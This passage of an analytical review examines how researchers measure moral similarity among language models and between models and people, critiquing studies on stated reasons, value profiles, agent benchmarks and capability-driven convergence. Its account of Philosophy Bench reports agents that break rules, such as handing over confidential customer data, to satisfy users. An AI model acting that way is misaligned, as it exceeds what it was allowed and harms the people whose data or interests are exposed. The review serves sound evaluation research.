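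Coordinates from different papers may not be comparable. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) assigns each question to one axis in advance and standardises the answers against individual survey respondents, while Nguyen and Ahmad derive the weights from country averages. To compare two models, it would be better to calculate the distance between their answers to all ten questions and list the questions that contribute most.

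## Same verdict, different reasons and different conduct

Even a complete list of two models' answers records only their verdicts. Two models can condemn the same acts for different reasons, and a model can condemn an act but still carry it out when a task calls for it.

Suppose A and B both give an 8 to a dealer who lies about a car's faulty brakes, A because the buyer could get hurt and B because sellers have a duty to tell the truth. Their ratings will differ for a lie that hurts nobody, such as the white lie in the invented table, which A rates 2 and B rates 6. They will also differ for a harmful truth, such as telling a violent man where his wife is hiding, which A will rate as worse than B does. Neither reason shows what A or B would tell the buyer if it were the one selling the car and had a monthly target to meet.

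Ordinary test items rarely separate harm from breach of duty, because acts that break a duty usually harm someone too. Suppose model A judges acts only by whether they cause harm, and model B only by whether they breach a duty. If 45 acts in 100 involve both, 45 involve neither, 5 involve only harm and 5 only a breach, the two models' ratings correlate at 0.80, although the models share no principle. If the four kinds of act were equally common, the correlation would be zero.

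### People and models give their reasons

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts and reasons for the same 500 short items. They took 100 from each of the five parts of ETHICS, an older set of moral test questions: commonsense morality, deontology (here, whether an excuse gets someone out of a duty), justice, utilitarianism and virtue. They tried to leave out items that factual knowledge or surface wording could settle. Three people from a pool of five judged each item, as did three models that the study calls frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) and four smaller open models.

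Each frontier model matched the majority human verdict on 88% to 89% of the items, and the open models on 79% to 86%. Average pairwise agreement was 0.912 among the frontier models and 0.881 among the people. With three raters and two possible verdicts, these averages imply that the frontier models split on about 66 of the 500 items and the people on about 89. The gap is roughly two standard errors, so it is suggestive at best, especially with only five people in the pool.

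The kappas in the paper are harder to compare. Kappa is 0.755 among people but up to 0.857 between a model and the human majority, although raw agreement is nearly the same. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 0.51 for the people and 0.22 for the models. Two raters who agree this often on a two-way choice can't have a chance level as low as 0.22. The model calculation probably pooled the labels from all five parts, so a model gets credit just for answering a question about excuses with a verdict about excuses. If chance agreement were the same as for the people, the 0.857 would be about 0.77.

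For three of the five parts, raters also chose their reasons from fixed lists. When they judged an act wrong, they ticked one or more of ten principles, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect. For an excuse, they picked one status: the duty was impossible to fulfil, the excuse was irrelevant, or the matter was morally right or morally wrong. Raters who chose morally right or morally wrong could also tick principles. For justice, they chose mainly between "deserved", "not deserved" and two options about partiality. Because raters could tick several principles, Machidon and colleagues measured agreement on them by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of principles both raters ticked divided by the number that either ticked. If one rater ticks harm and respect and another ticks harm and truthfulness, the overlap is one third.

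| Reasons | Two people | Two frontier models | Two open models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense principles (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.566 | 0.350 |
| Deontology principles (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.297 | 0.235 |
| Status of the excuse (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.522 | 0.537 |
| Justice reason (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.573 | 0.648 |

Agreement on reasons is well below agreement on verdicts in every column. A person's reasons matched a model's nearly as well as they matched another person's, although Machidon and colleagues emphasise the distance between people and models. The differences are only 0.03 to 0.10, and the last column includes the weaker open models. The similarity among the frontier models stands out more. Although these models come from three developers, their overlap on commonsense principles is 0.687, compared with 0.420 for people.

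Some of this overlap may be another easy-item effect. The figures are not corrected for chance, and harm accounts for 41% of the principles ticked by people and 35% of those ticked by frontier models. Two raters who tick harm by default will overlap on most items even if they don't reason alike about any of them.

People and models differed most in how they judged excuses. People most often called an excuse irrelevant (38%), while the frontier models most often called it morally wrong (57%). In one item, a driver who is asked whether to pay cash at the toll booth answers, "No because I stole this car." All three people and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the people marked it as irrelevant to the toll, while all the models marked it as morally wrong. Machidon and colleagues call this moral overreach. That seems fair for another item, in which several models found it morally wrong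 to skip today's dog walk because the dog had a walk yesterday. In the stolen car item, though, both labels are true, and the form allowed only one.

Models also cited promise-keeping much less than people did. It was the principle people cited most often in the deontology items, at 27%. If the cited principles reflect the real reasons for their judgements, people and models will probably disagree about a broken promise that does no harm and shows no disrespect.

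A model's agreement with human verdicts didn't predict how closely its reasons matched human reasons. Claude and Gemini agreed with the human majority almost equally often (0.889 and 0.887), but Gemini's mix of reasons was considerably further from the human mix than Claude's was. The comparison of reasons measures only how often each reason occurs over the whole set, not which items it occurs on.

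### Whether a stated reason is the real one

Machidon and colleagues treat the reasons as "expressed" grounds and don't claim that the reasons caused the verdicts. The reply format puts the verdict first, so unless a model had reasoned beforehand, it picked a principle to go with a verdict it had already given. Madur also found that switching on reasoning changed the framework label more often than the verdict. People may explain their judgements after the fact too, so the human column can't be taken as a record of their real grounds either.

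Changing the case is a better way to test why a model condemns an act than asking it for a reason. If A condemns the dealer's lie because of the harm, A should rate the lie as less wrong when the case is changed so that the brakes are fine, while B's rating should hardly change. The test needs no access to the model's inner workings, and it treats a model's reason as a pattern of ratings across many cases.

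Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ABHBench*, gave twelve older models three related dilemmas of this kind, 118 times each. When the choice was between an android and a human life, all twelve sacrificed the android in at least 94% of replies. When they had to shoot an android to get information needed for human safety, the share of replies that did so ranged from 0% for GPT-4o mini to 100% for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini both sacrificed the android every time in the first dilemma, but GPT-4.1 shot it in only 5% of replies in the other one. The principle that human life comes first could explain GPT-4.1 mini's answers, but GPT-4.1 must have been responding to something else as well, perhaps the act of killing or the less direct benefit. Further variants of the dilemmas could distinguish between those two explanations.

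### Stated values and chosen advice

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared models' self-reported values with their choices in everyday dilemmas. The self-reports came from the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents rate how much they resemble the person in each of 40 short descriptions. The ratings produce a score for each of Schwartz's ten basic values, such as benevolence, security and power.

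The researchers based the choices on 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. For each request, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote one action for each of the ten values. The researchers divided these 20 actions into five questions with four options each, making 15,000 questions in all. A respondent's scenario profile is the share of choices that went to each value. The respondents were ten models, five American and five Chinese, all since superseded, and 47 people in the United States who passed the attention checks.

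| Comparison of ten-value profiles | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two models, questionnaire | Above 0.85 for most pairs, 0.70 on average for pairs with Gemini |
| Two models, scenarios | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Two people | −0.79 to 0.98 |
| Models and people on average, questionnaire | 0.91 |
| Models and people on average, scenarios | 0.99 |
| Models, questionnaire and scenarios | 0.32 |
| People, questionnaire and scenarios | 0.41 |

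Huang and colleagues conclude that models have converged on one set of values, while people's values vary widely, and that models and people both fail to act on the values they state.

Models look more uniform than people partly because of how each was measured. Each person answered about 110 questions and nearly every model answered 15,000, so chance variation is almost twelve times as large in a person's profile as in a model's. People also repeated their choice only 69% of the time when they saw the same question again with its options reordered. A fairer comparison would calculate each model's profile from 110 questions as well.

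Two models could also choose different options in many scenarios and still have the same ten shares. The raw results are public, so anyone can calculate how often two models picked the same option.

Even the match in profiles may reflect how the options were written more than which values people and models hold. In one scenario, a separated parent is upset that the other parent plans to take their three-year-old to a new partner's house. One option is to propose a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed. Another is to use one's position as a parent to insist on being consulted about all such plans. The meeting is better advice whatever one's values are. If the actions written for some values generally sound more sensible, people and models will both choose those actions more often, even if they don't care more about the values behind them. That would explain why the scenario profiles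 agree so closely and why they match the questionnaire so poorly. Two experts matched actions to values with 91% accuracy, but this doesn't show that the actions for different values are equally good advice.

The correlations of 0.32 and 0.41 aren't separate findings either, because models resemble people on the questionnaire and even more so in the scenarios. Whatever separates the two measures for people will therefore also separate them for models. With only ten numbers in a profile, both correlations have very wide intervals, and the difference between them means little. Both also appear to compare group averages. If so, the 0.41 doesn't show how well individual people's choices followed their own values.

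In a further experiment, four models were told which value to look for, and they identified the matching action 88.7% of the time on average. Accuracy fell when they were told to play a person who strongly holds the value. Gemini had the largest drop, 3.9% on average. Huang and colleagues call this role-play resistance. But a person who prizes achievement doesn't always choose it, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable portrayals of such a person.

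The word "enacted" is too strong for these scenarios, because the models only chose between pieces of advice. They had nothing to carry out, and their choices had no consequences. The study is therefore better evidence that two kinds of question give different value profiles than that models act against their values.

### From answers to actions

Measuring conduct requires letting the model act. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) defines a judgement-action gap for each scenario as the difference between what a model judges right when it reads about someone else and what it does in a matched scenario where it is the agent and software logs its action. Psychologists have studied such gaps in people for decades. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives an example relevant to one column of the invented table: people's moral opinions about eating meat correlate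 only weakly with how they eat.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks about the same dilemma in three ways: "Is it right to report?", "Do people report?" and "Do you report?" The answer to the third question is a stated intention, which may differ from both the model's verdict and what the model does once it has a reporting tool.

The setting can change behaviour too. In *ABHBench*, nine of the twelve models behaved significantly differently in a text-only version of a scenario than in the matching scene from a video game. In the game, they played an android and had screenshots, dialogue and a memory of earlier events. The game changes several things at once, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

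Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, tested 14 models as agents on 4,335 tasks, each of which brings two values into conflict without naming them. Another model scored records of the agents' actions, using criteria that psychologists had checked. Dong and colleagues report that the models behaved much alike. Each model's average score over five moral foundations was between 5.94 and 6.27, apparently on a ten-point scale, and four models from three developers ranked the five foundations identically.

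But the models differed widely on individual moral foundations. Grok 4.20 scored 7.80 on authority, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.09. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 3.49 on care, compared with an average of 6.35 across the models.

The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it step by step, also affected the scores. When Dong and colleagues ran three of the models in four harnesses, 74% of the scores for individual values moved by more than one point. They consider this comparable to the difference between model families, which they put at 0.33 to 1.25 points. But that range comes from scores averaged over many values, which vary less than single scores. The spread of almost six points on authority suggests that the choice of model still matters a great deal.

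### One hundred tasks with a rule in the way

Brady and Mandel built *Philosophy Bench* (2026) from tasks on which models are likely to differ. In each of the 100 scenarios, the action with the best outcome breaks a rule. The model works in a simulated customer database, code repository, support desk or warehouse, and the transcript includes its tool use. In one scenario, a head of sales demands confidential customer data before a deadline. In another, a doctor wants to bypass the protocol to get a child into a cancer study.

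Brady and Mandel wrote three to five possible courses of action for each scenario and labelled each one +1 (breaks the rule for the outcome), −1 (keeps the rule) or 0 (a compromise). Evasions, incompetent attempts and refusals that neither approach would endorse count as "botched" and get no score. The benchmark reports a model's mean score, its share of botched tasks, and a combination of the two:

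$$\text{weighted score} = \text{mean score} \times (1 - \text{botched share}).$$

The weighting stops a model from looking principled just by avoiding hard tasks. But it also moves the score of a model that often evades closer to zero, the score of a model that always compromises, so the two figures are more informative when reported separately.

The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports that the models acted quite differently. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would have violated a duty, and recent Claude models differed most from the others on honesty. Grok 4.2 was the most outcome-oriented and carried out requests that other models refused. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its behaviour most when the system prompt favoured one approach. OpenAI's GPT-5 models had the lowest error rate, 12.8%, but mostly avoided moral language and deferred to what the user wanted.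 Newer models have since replaced all of these.

Three models, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, decide by majority vote which course of action a transcript shows. They see descriptions of the possible actions but not their scores, which is a sensible way to keep the scores from influencing the votes. Opus 4.7 still votes on its own transcripts, and the panel includes no model from Grok's developer. A single biased vote can decide the result only when the other two models disagree.

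Errors that the judges share are a bigger concern. If each judge misclassified 10% of transcripts independently, and always into the same wrong category, the majority would be wrong on 2.8%. If all three made the same mistakes, it would be wrong on the full 10%. Machidon and colleagues found overlap in the reasons given by models from these three developers, which makes independence doubtful. How much this matters depends on the task. A log shows fairly plainly whether an agent sent the customer data, but whether a refusal was principled or botched is a judgement call. That distinction strongly affects the scores of a model that refuses as often as Claude does. Human ratings of a sample of refusals would be the most useful check.

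The labels also imply reasons for what a model does. When a user asks for the rule-breaking action, a model that just obeys gets the same +1 as one that has weighed the consequences. The Decoder reports that Grok did what users asked with little moral reflection, which fits obedience at least as well as consequentialism. Scenarios where the user insists on the rule but the better outcome requires disobedience would distinguish obedience from consequentialism.

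### Whether the actions contradict the ratings

Two models can act very differently even when their ratings are very highly correlated. Suppose both models give ten requests the same wrongness ratings, with one request at each point from 1 to 10. One model carries out requests rated 3 or lower, and the other carries out those rated 8 or lower. Their ratings agree perfectly by every coefficient, but they act differently on five of the ten requests, and kappa for their actions is 0.19. The models differ in how much wrongness they will accept to satisfy a user, which a rating of the act alone doesn't measure.

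The choice of items would also produce a contrast. The correlations of 0.97 and above come from acts that almost everybody judges alike, whereas Brady and Mandel included only scenarios with a defensible action on each side. The same models might well disagree about these 100 scenarios even if they only had to rate them. Philosophy Bench therefore doesn't refute the high correlations. It also doesn't establish a gap between judgement and action, because it has no ratings of the same scenarios by the same models.

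The public repository contains results only for Opus 4.7, so readers can't yet check which tasks two models differed on. With the other models' transcripts, they could calculate agreement on each task. They could then rerun each scenario as a question about someone else's conduct to see how much of the difference between Claude and Grok is already present in their verdicts.

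## Whether moral similarity grows with capability

Capable models may agree with each other more than weak ones do. If so, many of today's disagreements could disappear as models improve. Mazeika and colleagues reported such a trend in February 2025 and named it utility convergence.

They started from the utilities fitted to their 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They calculated the cosine similarity between every two models' utilities and arranged the models in a grid by their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Similarity rose towards the high-scoring corner. (The paper puts the number of models at 23, but its appendix lists 33 for most of the experiments. All are old by now, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest.)

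A second graph groups each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score and shows how much their utilities for the same outcome vary. This spread falls as scores rise. The graph adds little to the grid. When utilities have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average squared difference between two models is $2(1 - r)$, so a smaller spread means a higher correlation among neighbours.

Mazeika and colleagues hypothesise that overlapping pre-training data drives the convergence. Large models tend to represent facts in similar ways, and the same may be true of value judgements. None of their experiments varies the pre-training data to test this.

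The grid shows converging moral values only if weak models' utilities are as reliable as strong models', the outcomes test moral views, the models are independent of each other, and capability itself causes the convergence. There are reasons to doubt all four conditions.

### Noise in weaker models' answers

Small models' choices were less transitive and harder to fit with any set of utilities, so the utilities fitted to them are probably less reliable. If two models' stable utilities correlate at 0.80, the attenuation formula gives a measured correlation of 0.40 when both have a reliability of 0.5, and 0.76 when both have a reliability of 0.95. Noise alone could therefore produce a grid like the published one.

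One could check this by randomly splitting each model's choices into two halves, fitting utilities to each half and correlating the results. This would give a reliability for every model, which could then be used to correct the grid. The paper's checks on wording, language and temperature cover only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but the doubt concerns much weaker models. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) found consistent preferences across two methods of measurement, but only in frontier models.

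Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence that the trend isn't just an effect of measurement. They trained simple predictors to recover the utilities from a model's internal activations, and these worked better for larger models, which could mean that larger models have more settled preferences. But the predictors and the utilities were both based on the same choices, so noise in those choices would have made the predictors less accurate too.

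Correcting for reliability would not remove the effect of misunderstandings on measured similarity. A small model that misreads "The Federal Reserve raises interest rates by 2%" may misread it every time, which lowers its agreement with other models but not its reliability. Similarity would then rise with capability because more capable models understand the outcomes better. Asking each model factual questions about the outcomes, and dropping the outcomes it misunderstands, would help separate understanding from values.

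Newer models provide some evidence against noise being the whole explanation. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. Preferences again became stronger and more transitive with capability. On tasks from different occupations, weak models' preferences tended to correlate more with those of other weak models, and strong models' preferences with those of other strong ones. If weak models had the strong models' preferences plus noise, a weak model should correlate better with a strong model than with another weak one, because only one of them would be noisy. So weak and strong models probably differ in what they prefer, at least for this kind of choice. The evidence is thin, since each correlation covers only nine sectors of the economy,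 and a preference for one kind of work over another, such as technical work over real estate, isn't a moral judgement.

Repeating the same question also isn't enough to establish reliability. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compared five models on 15 outcomes with several measuring instruments. It estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the differences between models would be reproduced with another instrument. The estimates ranged from 0 to 0.894, and only the result on keeping or losing human oversight looked reproducible. Stable answers can also produce a low value, because if all five models had the same preference, there would be no difference between them to reproduce.

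### What the 500 outcomes measure

The paper prints 20 of the outcomes as examples. Twelve are about the model's own possessions, jobs or activities, such as receiving a horse, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's or spending an hour on an essay about Hume. A few of the others, such as a national carbon tax or citizenship for AIs in Japan, are ones informed people disagree about. If these examples are typical, the grid is mostly not about morality.

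Many comparisons also have an obviously better side. The example outcomes include both receiving \$10 and receiving \$500,000, and both a fall in global poverty and the asteroid. Any model that understands the outcomes will order these pairs the same way. The same is true of some later sets of outcomes. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), the low-utility examples for religions, animals and countries include saving one Muslim, one cockroach and one Turkmenistan. These rank low partly because one is the smallest number on offer. A model that learned only that saving more is better would agree with others on much of such a set.

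A test for moral convergence would recalculate the grid using only contested items, after subtracting the average utility of each outcome. Mazeika and colleagues also fitted utilities for 150 US policy proposals, which would be a suitable set. They report that most models cluster together politically, but they don't show whether the clustering is tighter among more capable models. The method can detect political disagreement. When Llama 3.3 70B played various politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at 0.13.

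The scenario profiles that Huang and colleagues compared correlated at 0.99 or more for every pair of models, which left almost no room for similarity to increase with capability. Wang and colleagues' models also had similar preferences among ten types of question, with a median correlation of about 0.79. But the researchers had written one type to elicit the kind of text that models produce when they can write whatever they like, and nearly every model ranked it first, which raises all the correlations.

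### Families, release dates and training methods

Of the 33 models in the appendix, 14 are versions of Qwen and nine are versions of Llama. Both families have members at both ends of the capability range, so the similarity within each family needn't create a trend. But it does leave the grid with far fewer independent comparisons than cells. The trend could also come from which models are in the high-scoring groups, because the description of the nearest-neighbour measure doesn't mention excluding models from the same developer.

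A newer study shows how much one family can matter. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 106 models and about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey on a common scale of ten values. They conclude that advanced models converge on a narrow core of values, while smaller open models scatter. For 22 of the models, they list the distance from the average person. Grouping the listed distances by developer gives a different picture:

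| Models | Number | Average distance from people | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 1.04 | 0.95 to 1.14 |
| Other frontier models | 6 | 0.86 | 0.54 to 1.51 |
| Smaller open models | 10 | 0.75 | 0.41 to 1.15 |

Only OpenAI's models form a tight group. The other frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.51 and Doubao 1.5 at 0.54, vary more than the small ones do. These figures measure each model's distance from people, so they don't directly measure how far apart two models are. Still, they don't support the claim that frontier models in general have converged.

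A regression on pairs of models can separate family from capability:

$$s_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 F_{ij} + \beta_2 c_i + \beta_3 c_j + \beta_4 c_i c_j + \epsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of models $i$ and $j$, $F_{ij}$ is 1 if they have the same developer and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ and $c_j$ are their capability scores. Kim, Garg and colleagues fitted a regression of this kind to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Across 71 models on one leaderboard, two models agreed on average 60% of the time when both were wrong, while random choices among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Having the same developer added about 2 percentage points. When both models were one standard deviation above average in accuracy, agreement was about 13 points higher than for two average models. The trend in errors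 therefore isn't explained only by shared developers. The same regression would work for moral similarity, with the reliabilities as further predictors and a permutation test in place of the usual standard errors.

Capability also rises with release date. The older Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 models generally score lower than their successors, which had newer training data and different post-training. The Qwen2.5 models in Mazeika and colleagues' list allow a better comparison, because they come in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and were released together and trained in broadly the same way. If the larger ones are more similar to GPT-4o or Claude, size is a more likely explanation than date. Comparing models of similar capability from different years would test the effect of date.

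Training methods can make similarity rise with capability even if no model's preferences change. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested models on risky choices, and the frontier models formed two clusters, reasoning models and conversational models. If models correlated at 0.9 within a cluster and 0.5 across clusters, ten models split evenly would have an average correlation of 0.68, while nine reasoning models and one conversational model would average 0.82. If reasoning models are more common among the most capable models, average similarity will rise with capability for that reason alone. Calculating the trend separately for each type of model would remove this effect.

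### Similar mistakes and the need for an answer key

The best-known evidence that models become more alike as they become more capable comes from questions with right answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, analysed 130 models' answers to two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. They found that models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

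Accurate models agree whenever both are right, so Goel and colleagues devised Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), a version of kappa that redefines observed and expected agreement.

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each answers at random according to its own probabilities. For one question, it is the sum of $p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$ over the options $o$, and the measure averages this over all questions. Expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, depends on $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$, the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. If every question has $m$ options,

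$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1 \bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1 - \bar{p}_1)(1 - \bar{p}_2)}{m - 1}.$$

The first term is the chance that both models are right. The second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option if they spread their errors evenly. With four options and fully confident answers, two models that are each right 90% of the time have an expected agreement of 81%. If they actually agree on 90% of the questions, CAPA is 0.46. Two models with 50% accuracy would have the same CAPA if they agreed on only 64% of the questions.

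Contested moral items have no correct option, so $\bar{p}$ is undefined. Researchers can still choose an answer key, but their choice can change the result considerably. Suppose two models give the same verdict on 80 of 100 yes-or-no dilemmas. If each matches the key on 50 dilemmas, expected agreement is 50% and CAPA is 0.60. With a different key that each matches on 80, expected agreement is 68% and CAPA falls to 0.38, even though the models' answers are the same. Using the majority human verdict as the key would show whether models depart from the majority on the same items, but it is a poor standard where people split 52 to 48. Kappa and correlations between deviations from the human average can be calculated without a key.

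CAPA has a noise problem too. If two identical models always give the right option a probability of 0.7 and each of three wrong options 0.1, observed and expected agreement are both 0.52, so CAPA is zero. Weaker models are often less certain, so their similarity can look too low. Goel and colleagues found the same upward trend when they counted only each model's top answer, which avoids this problem, though near-ties can still go either way. The trend disappeared when they used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares the probabilities directly and treats identical models as identical. But that distance doesn't adjust for accuracy and can make two very uncertain models look alike, so the flat result doesn't refute the trend.

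The trend in mistakes was steeper among models with instruction tuning, a form of post-training, than among base models. The trend in mistakes makes a similar trend in moral judgements more plausible, because it suggests that models' agreement can grow for reasons other than the truth of their answers. But wrong answers in chemistry and verdicts on euthanasia may have quite different causes, and only the moral ratings can show whether the trend extends to moral judgements.

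### Closer to each other and further from people

Even if models are really converging, they may not be approaching human views. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models from six providers rate 116 short vignettes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Kirgis then compared their ratings with those that a nationally representative sample of Americans had given the same vignettes in an earlier study. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely, with the widest gap on loyalty.

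Ratings also differed between providers. On a two-dimensional map of the ratings, OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 Turbo formed a separate cluster. For almost all providers, larger and newer models were further from the human average than smaller and older ones, mostly because they gave less weight to loyalty and authority.

Kirgis calls the findings preliminary. The movement away from people is based on reading the map, without a statistical test, and there are only two to six models per provider. Kirgis calculated ratings for xAI's models and most of OpenAI's from the probabilities of the top three answers, but averaged ten replies for the others. Larger models are also often newer, so the comparison, like Mazeika and colleagues' grid, can't separate capability from date.

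The pattern is still a useful warning that newer models can agree much more closely with each other while moving further from people. For example, if people rate an act of disloyalty 3, and two old models rate it 2 and 3.5, their successors could rate it 1 and 1.2.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, found the opposite trend relative to people. The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare. Takemoto put its dilemmas to 75 model configurations and estimated how much each of nine factors, such as age, species or the number of lives, affected a model's choices. The distance $D$ between a model's nine effects and the human ones fell with the number of parameters $S$:

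$$D \propto S^{-0.10}.$$

A tenfold increase in size cuts the distance from human judgements by about 21%. The trend remained after Takemoto controlled for model family, release date and reasoning, though the control for date is weak because 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025. Noise may also explain part of the trend. A model that answered at random would have nine effects near zero, which is some way from people's, so a larger model could move closer just by responding to what the dilemma says.

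Takemoto's result supports a firmer conclusion about similarity between models than Kirgis's does. Two models can't be further apart than the sum of their distances from people, so if both distances shrank towards zero, the models would have to converge. If the distances grew, the models could move together or apart. Takemoto also notes that large models' distances from people vary less, but two models at the same distance can lie on opposite sides of the human average. He leaves open whether large models are approaching a common moral profile or just answering more consistently.

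The two studies can both be right. Takemoto's nine factors include sparing humans over pets and more people over fewer, on which most people agree, so a model that gets better at easy judgements will move towards the human average. Kirgis's vignettes include many about loyalty, authority and sanctity, which liberals and conservatives weigh differently. Whether more capable models judge more like people may therefore depend on how much people disagree about the items. Both studies have ratings or effects for every model, so researchers could calculate the distances between models from the same data as the distances from people, then compare them with capability separately for easy and contested items.

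## Shared training, human consensus or convergent values

If two models from different developers still judge contested acts alike after all corrections for noise, easy items and wording, their similarity could have at least five causes.

Two models may agree on a moral question because they learned from the same pre-training text, since developers use many of the same websites, books and code. One model may be a copy of the other with further training (fine-tuning), or may have been trained on the other's outputs (distillation). Their developers may have had similar aims in post-training, such as making an assistant that helps people without offending them. Both models may have learned accurately what most people think. Or good reasoning may lead capable reasoners to the same values wherever they start.

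| Explanation | Where it predicts high similarity | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping text | Between base models, before any post-training | Models trained on separate text being just as similar |
| Descent or distillation | Between relatives, even on arbitrary quirks | Unrelated models having the same quirks |
| Similar post-training aims | Between assistants more than between their base models | Similarity surviving a change of aims |
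| Learned human consensus | On items where people agree, with little left after subtracting the human average | Models departing from the human average in the same way |
| Convergent values | On contested items, more so among capable models, whatever their data and aims | Capable models with different aims staying apart |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A distilled model, for instance, may get its picture of human consensus from its teacher. So we want to know how much of the similarity each cause accounts for.

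### Why a high correlation settles so little

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a finding $D$ on the odds between two explanations:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

Suppose a raw correlation above 0.9 on an ordinary set of moral items has probability 0.9 under shared training and 0.8 under convergent values. Observing it would multiply the odds in favour of shared training by $0.9/0.8 = 1.125$. Someone who started at even odds would then give shared training a probability of 53%. It would take 20 such findings, all independent, to get from even odds to more than ten to one.

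The finding is weak evidence because easy items make a high correlation likely under all five explanations. A finding is much stronger evidence when its probability differs greatly between explanations. Suppose that agreement on contested items, between models with separate data and aims, has a probability of 0.6 under convergence and 0.1 under shared training. Observing it would multiply the odds of convergence relative to shared training by six.

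### Galton's problem

Findings about related models aren't independent, a problem anthropologists call Galton's problem. In 1888 Edward Tylor reported that certain marriage customs tended to occur together across some 350 societies, and he took this as evidence of how institutions develop. Francis Galton asked how many of the societies were independent cases. Neighbours borrow customs and later generations inherit them, so a custom that was invented once and spread to twenty societies can be mistaken for twenty independent pieces of evidence.

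The formula for clustered items gives a rough estimate of how much information is lost when models' answers are correlated. If the answers of 20 models correlate at 0.5 because of common sources, they carry about as much information as $20/(1 + 19 \times 0.5) = 1.9$ independent models.

Anthropologists often account for shared ancestry by sampling one society from each language family. The nearest equivalent here is to keep one model per developer, but this only addresses descent within a model family. Developers still draw on the same public web and may train on each other's outputs, so a panel of models from ten companies could contain none that is independent of the others.

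### Changing one cause at a time

Experiments that hold one cause fixed and vary another avoid much of this problem. One such experiment used the same preference data to train models from different starting points.

A reward model is a language model that developers retrain to score answers by how much people would like them. Its scores then guide the post-training of an assistant. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every word or word part in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about agency, such as "success", and Gemma-based ones to words about communion, such as "friends". When one developer trained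 reward models from both base models with the same preference data, the top answers were variants of "Freedom" for Llama and of "Love" for Gemma.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human preferences, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then stabilised about a third of the way through without closing. In runs with other data, it took roughly 100,000 preferences to mitigate the gap. Even after that many, reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma.

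Google and Meta had already post-trained the two starting models, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training. But Christian and colleagues also found the same lean in the word probabilities of the pure base models, which suggests that it began there. The difference is one of degree, because both groups of reward models preferred communion overall, which is another shared profile. In the ten highest-scoring answers, Gemma-based reward models had on average five communion words and no agency words, and Llama-based ones had 3.7 and 2.3. One-word answers also differ from judgements about acts. Still, the experiment shows that models trained on the same preference data can end up with different values.

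Comparing base models with their post-trained versions shows what post-training adds. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of seven such pairs. Activations are the numbers inside a network as it reads a text. For each of five moral foundations, they averaged the activations for scenarios about that foundation and subtracted the average for other scenarios, which gave a direction in the network's internal space. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with a foundation lay further along its direction than other posts.

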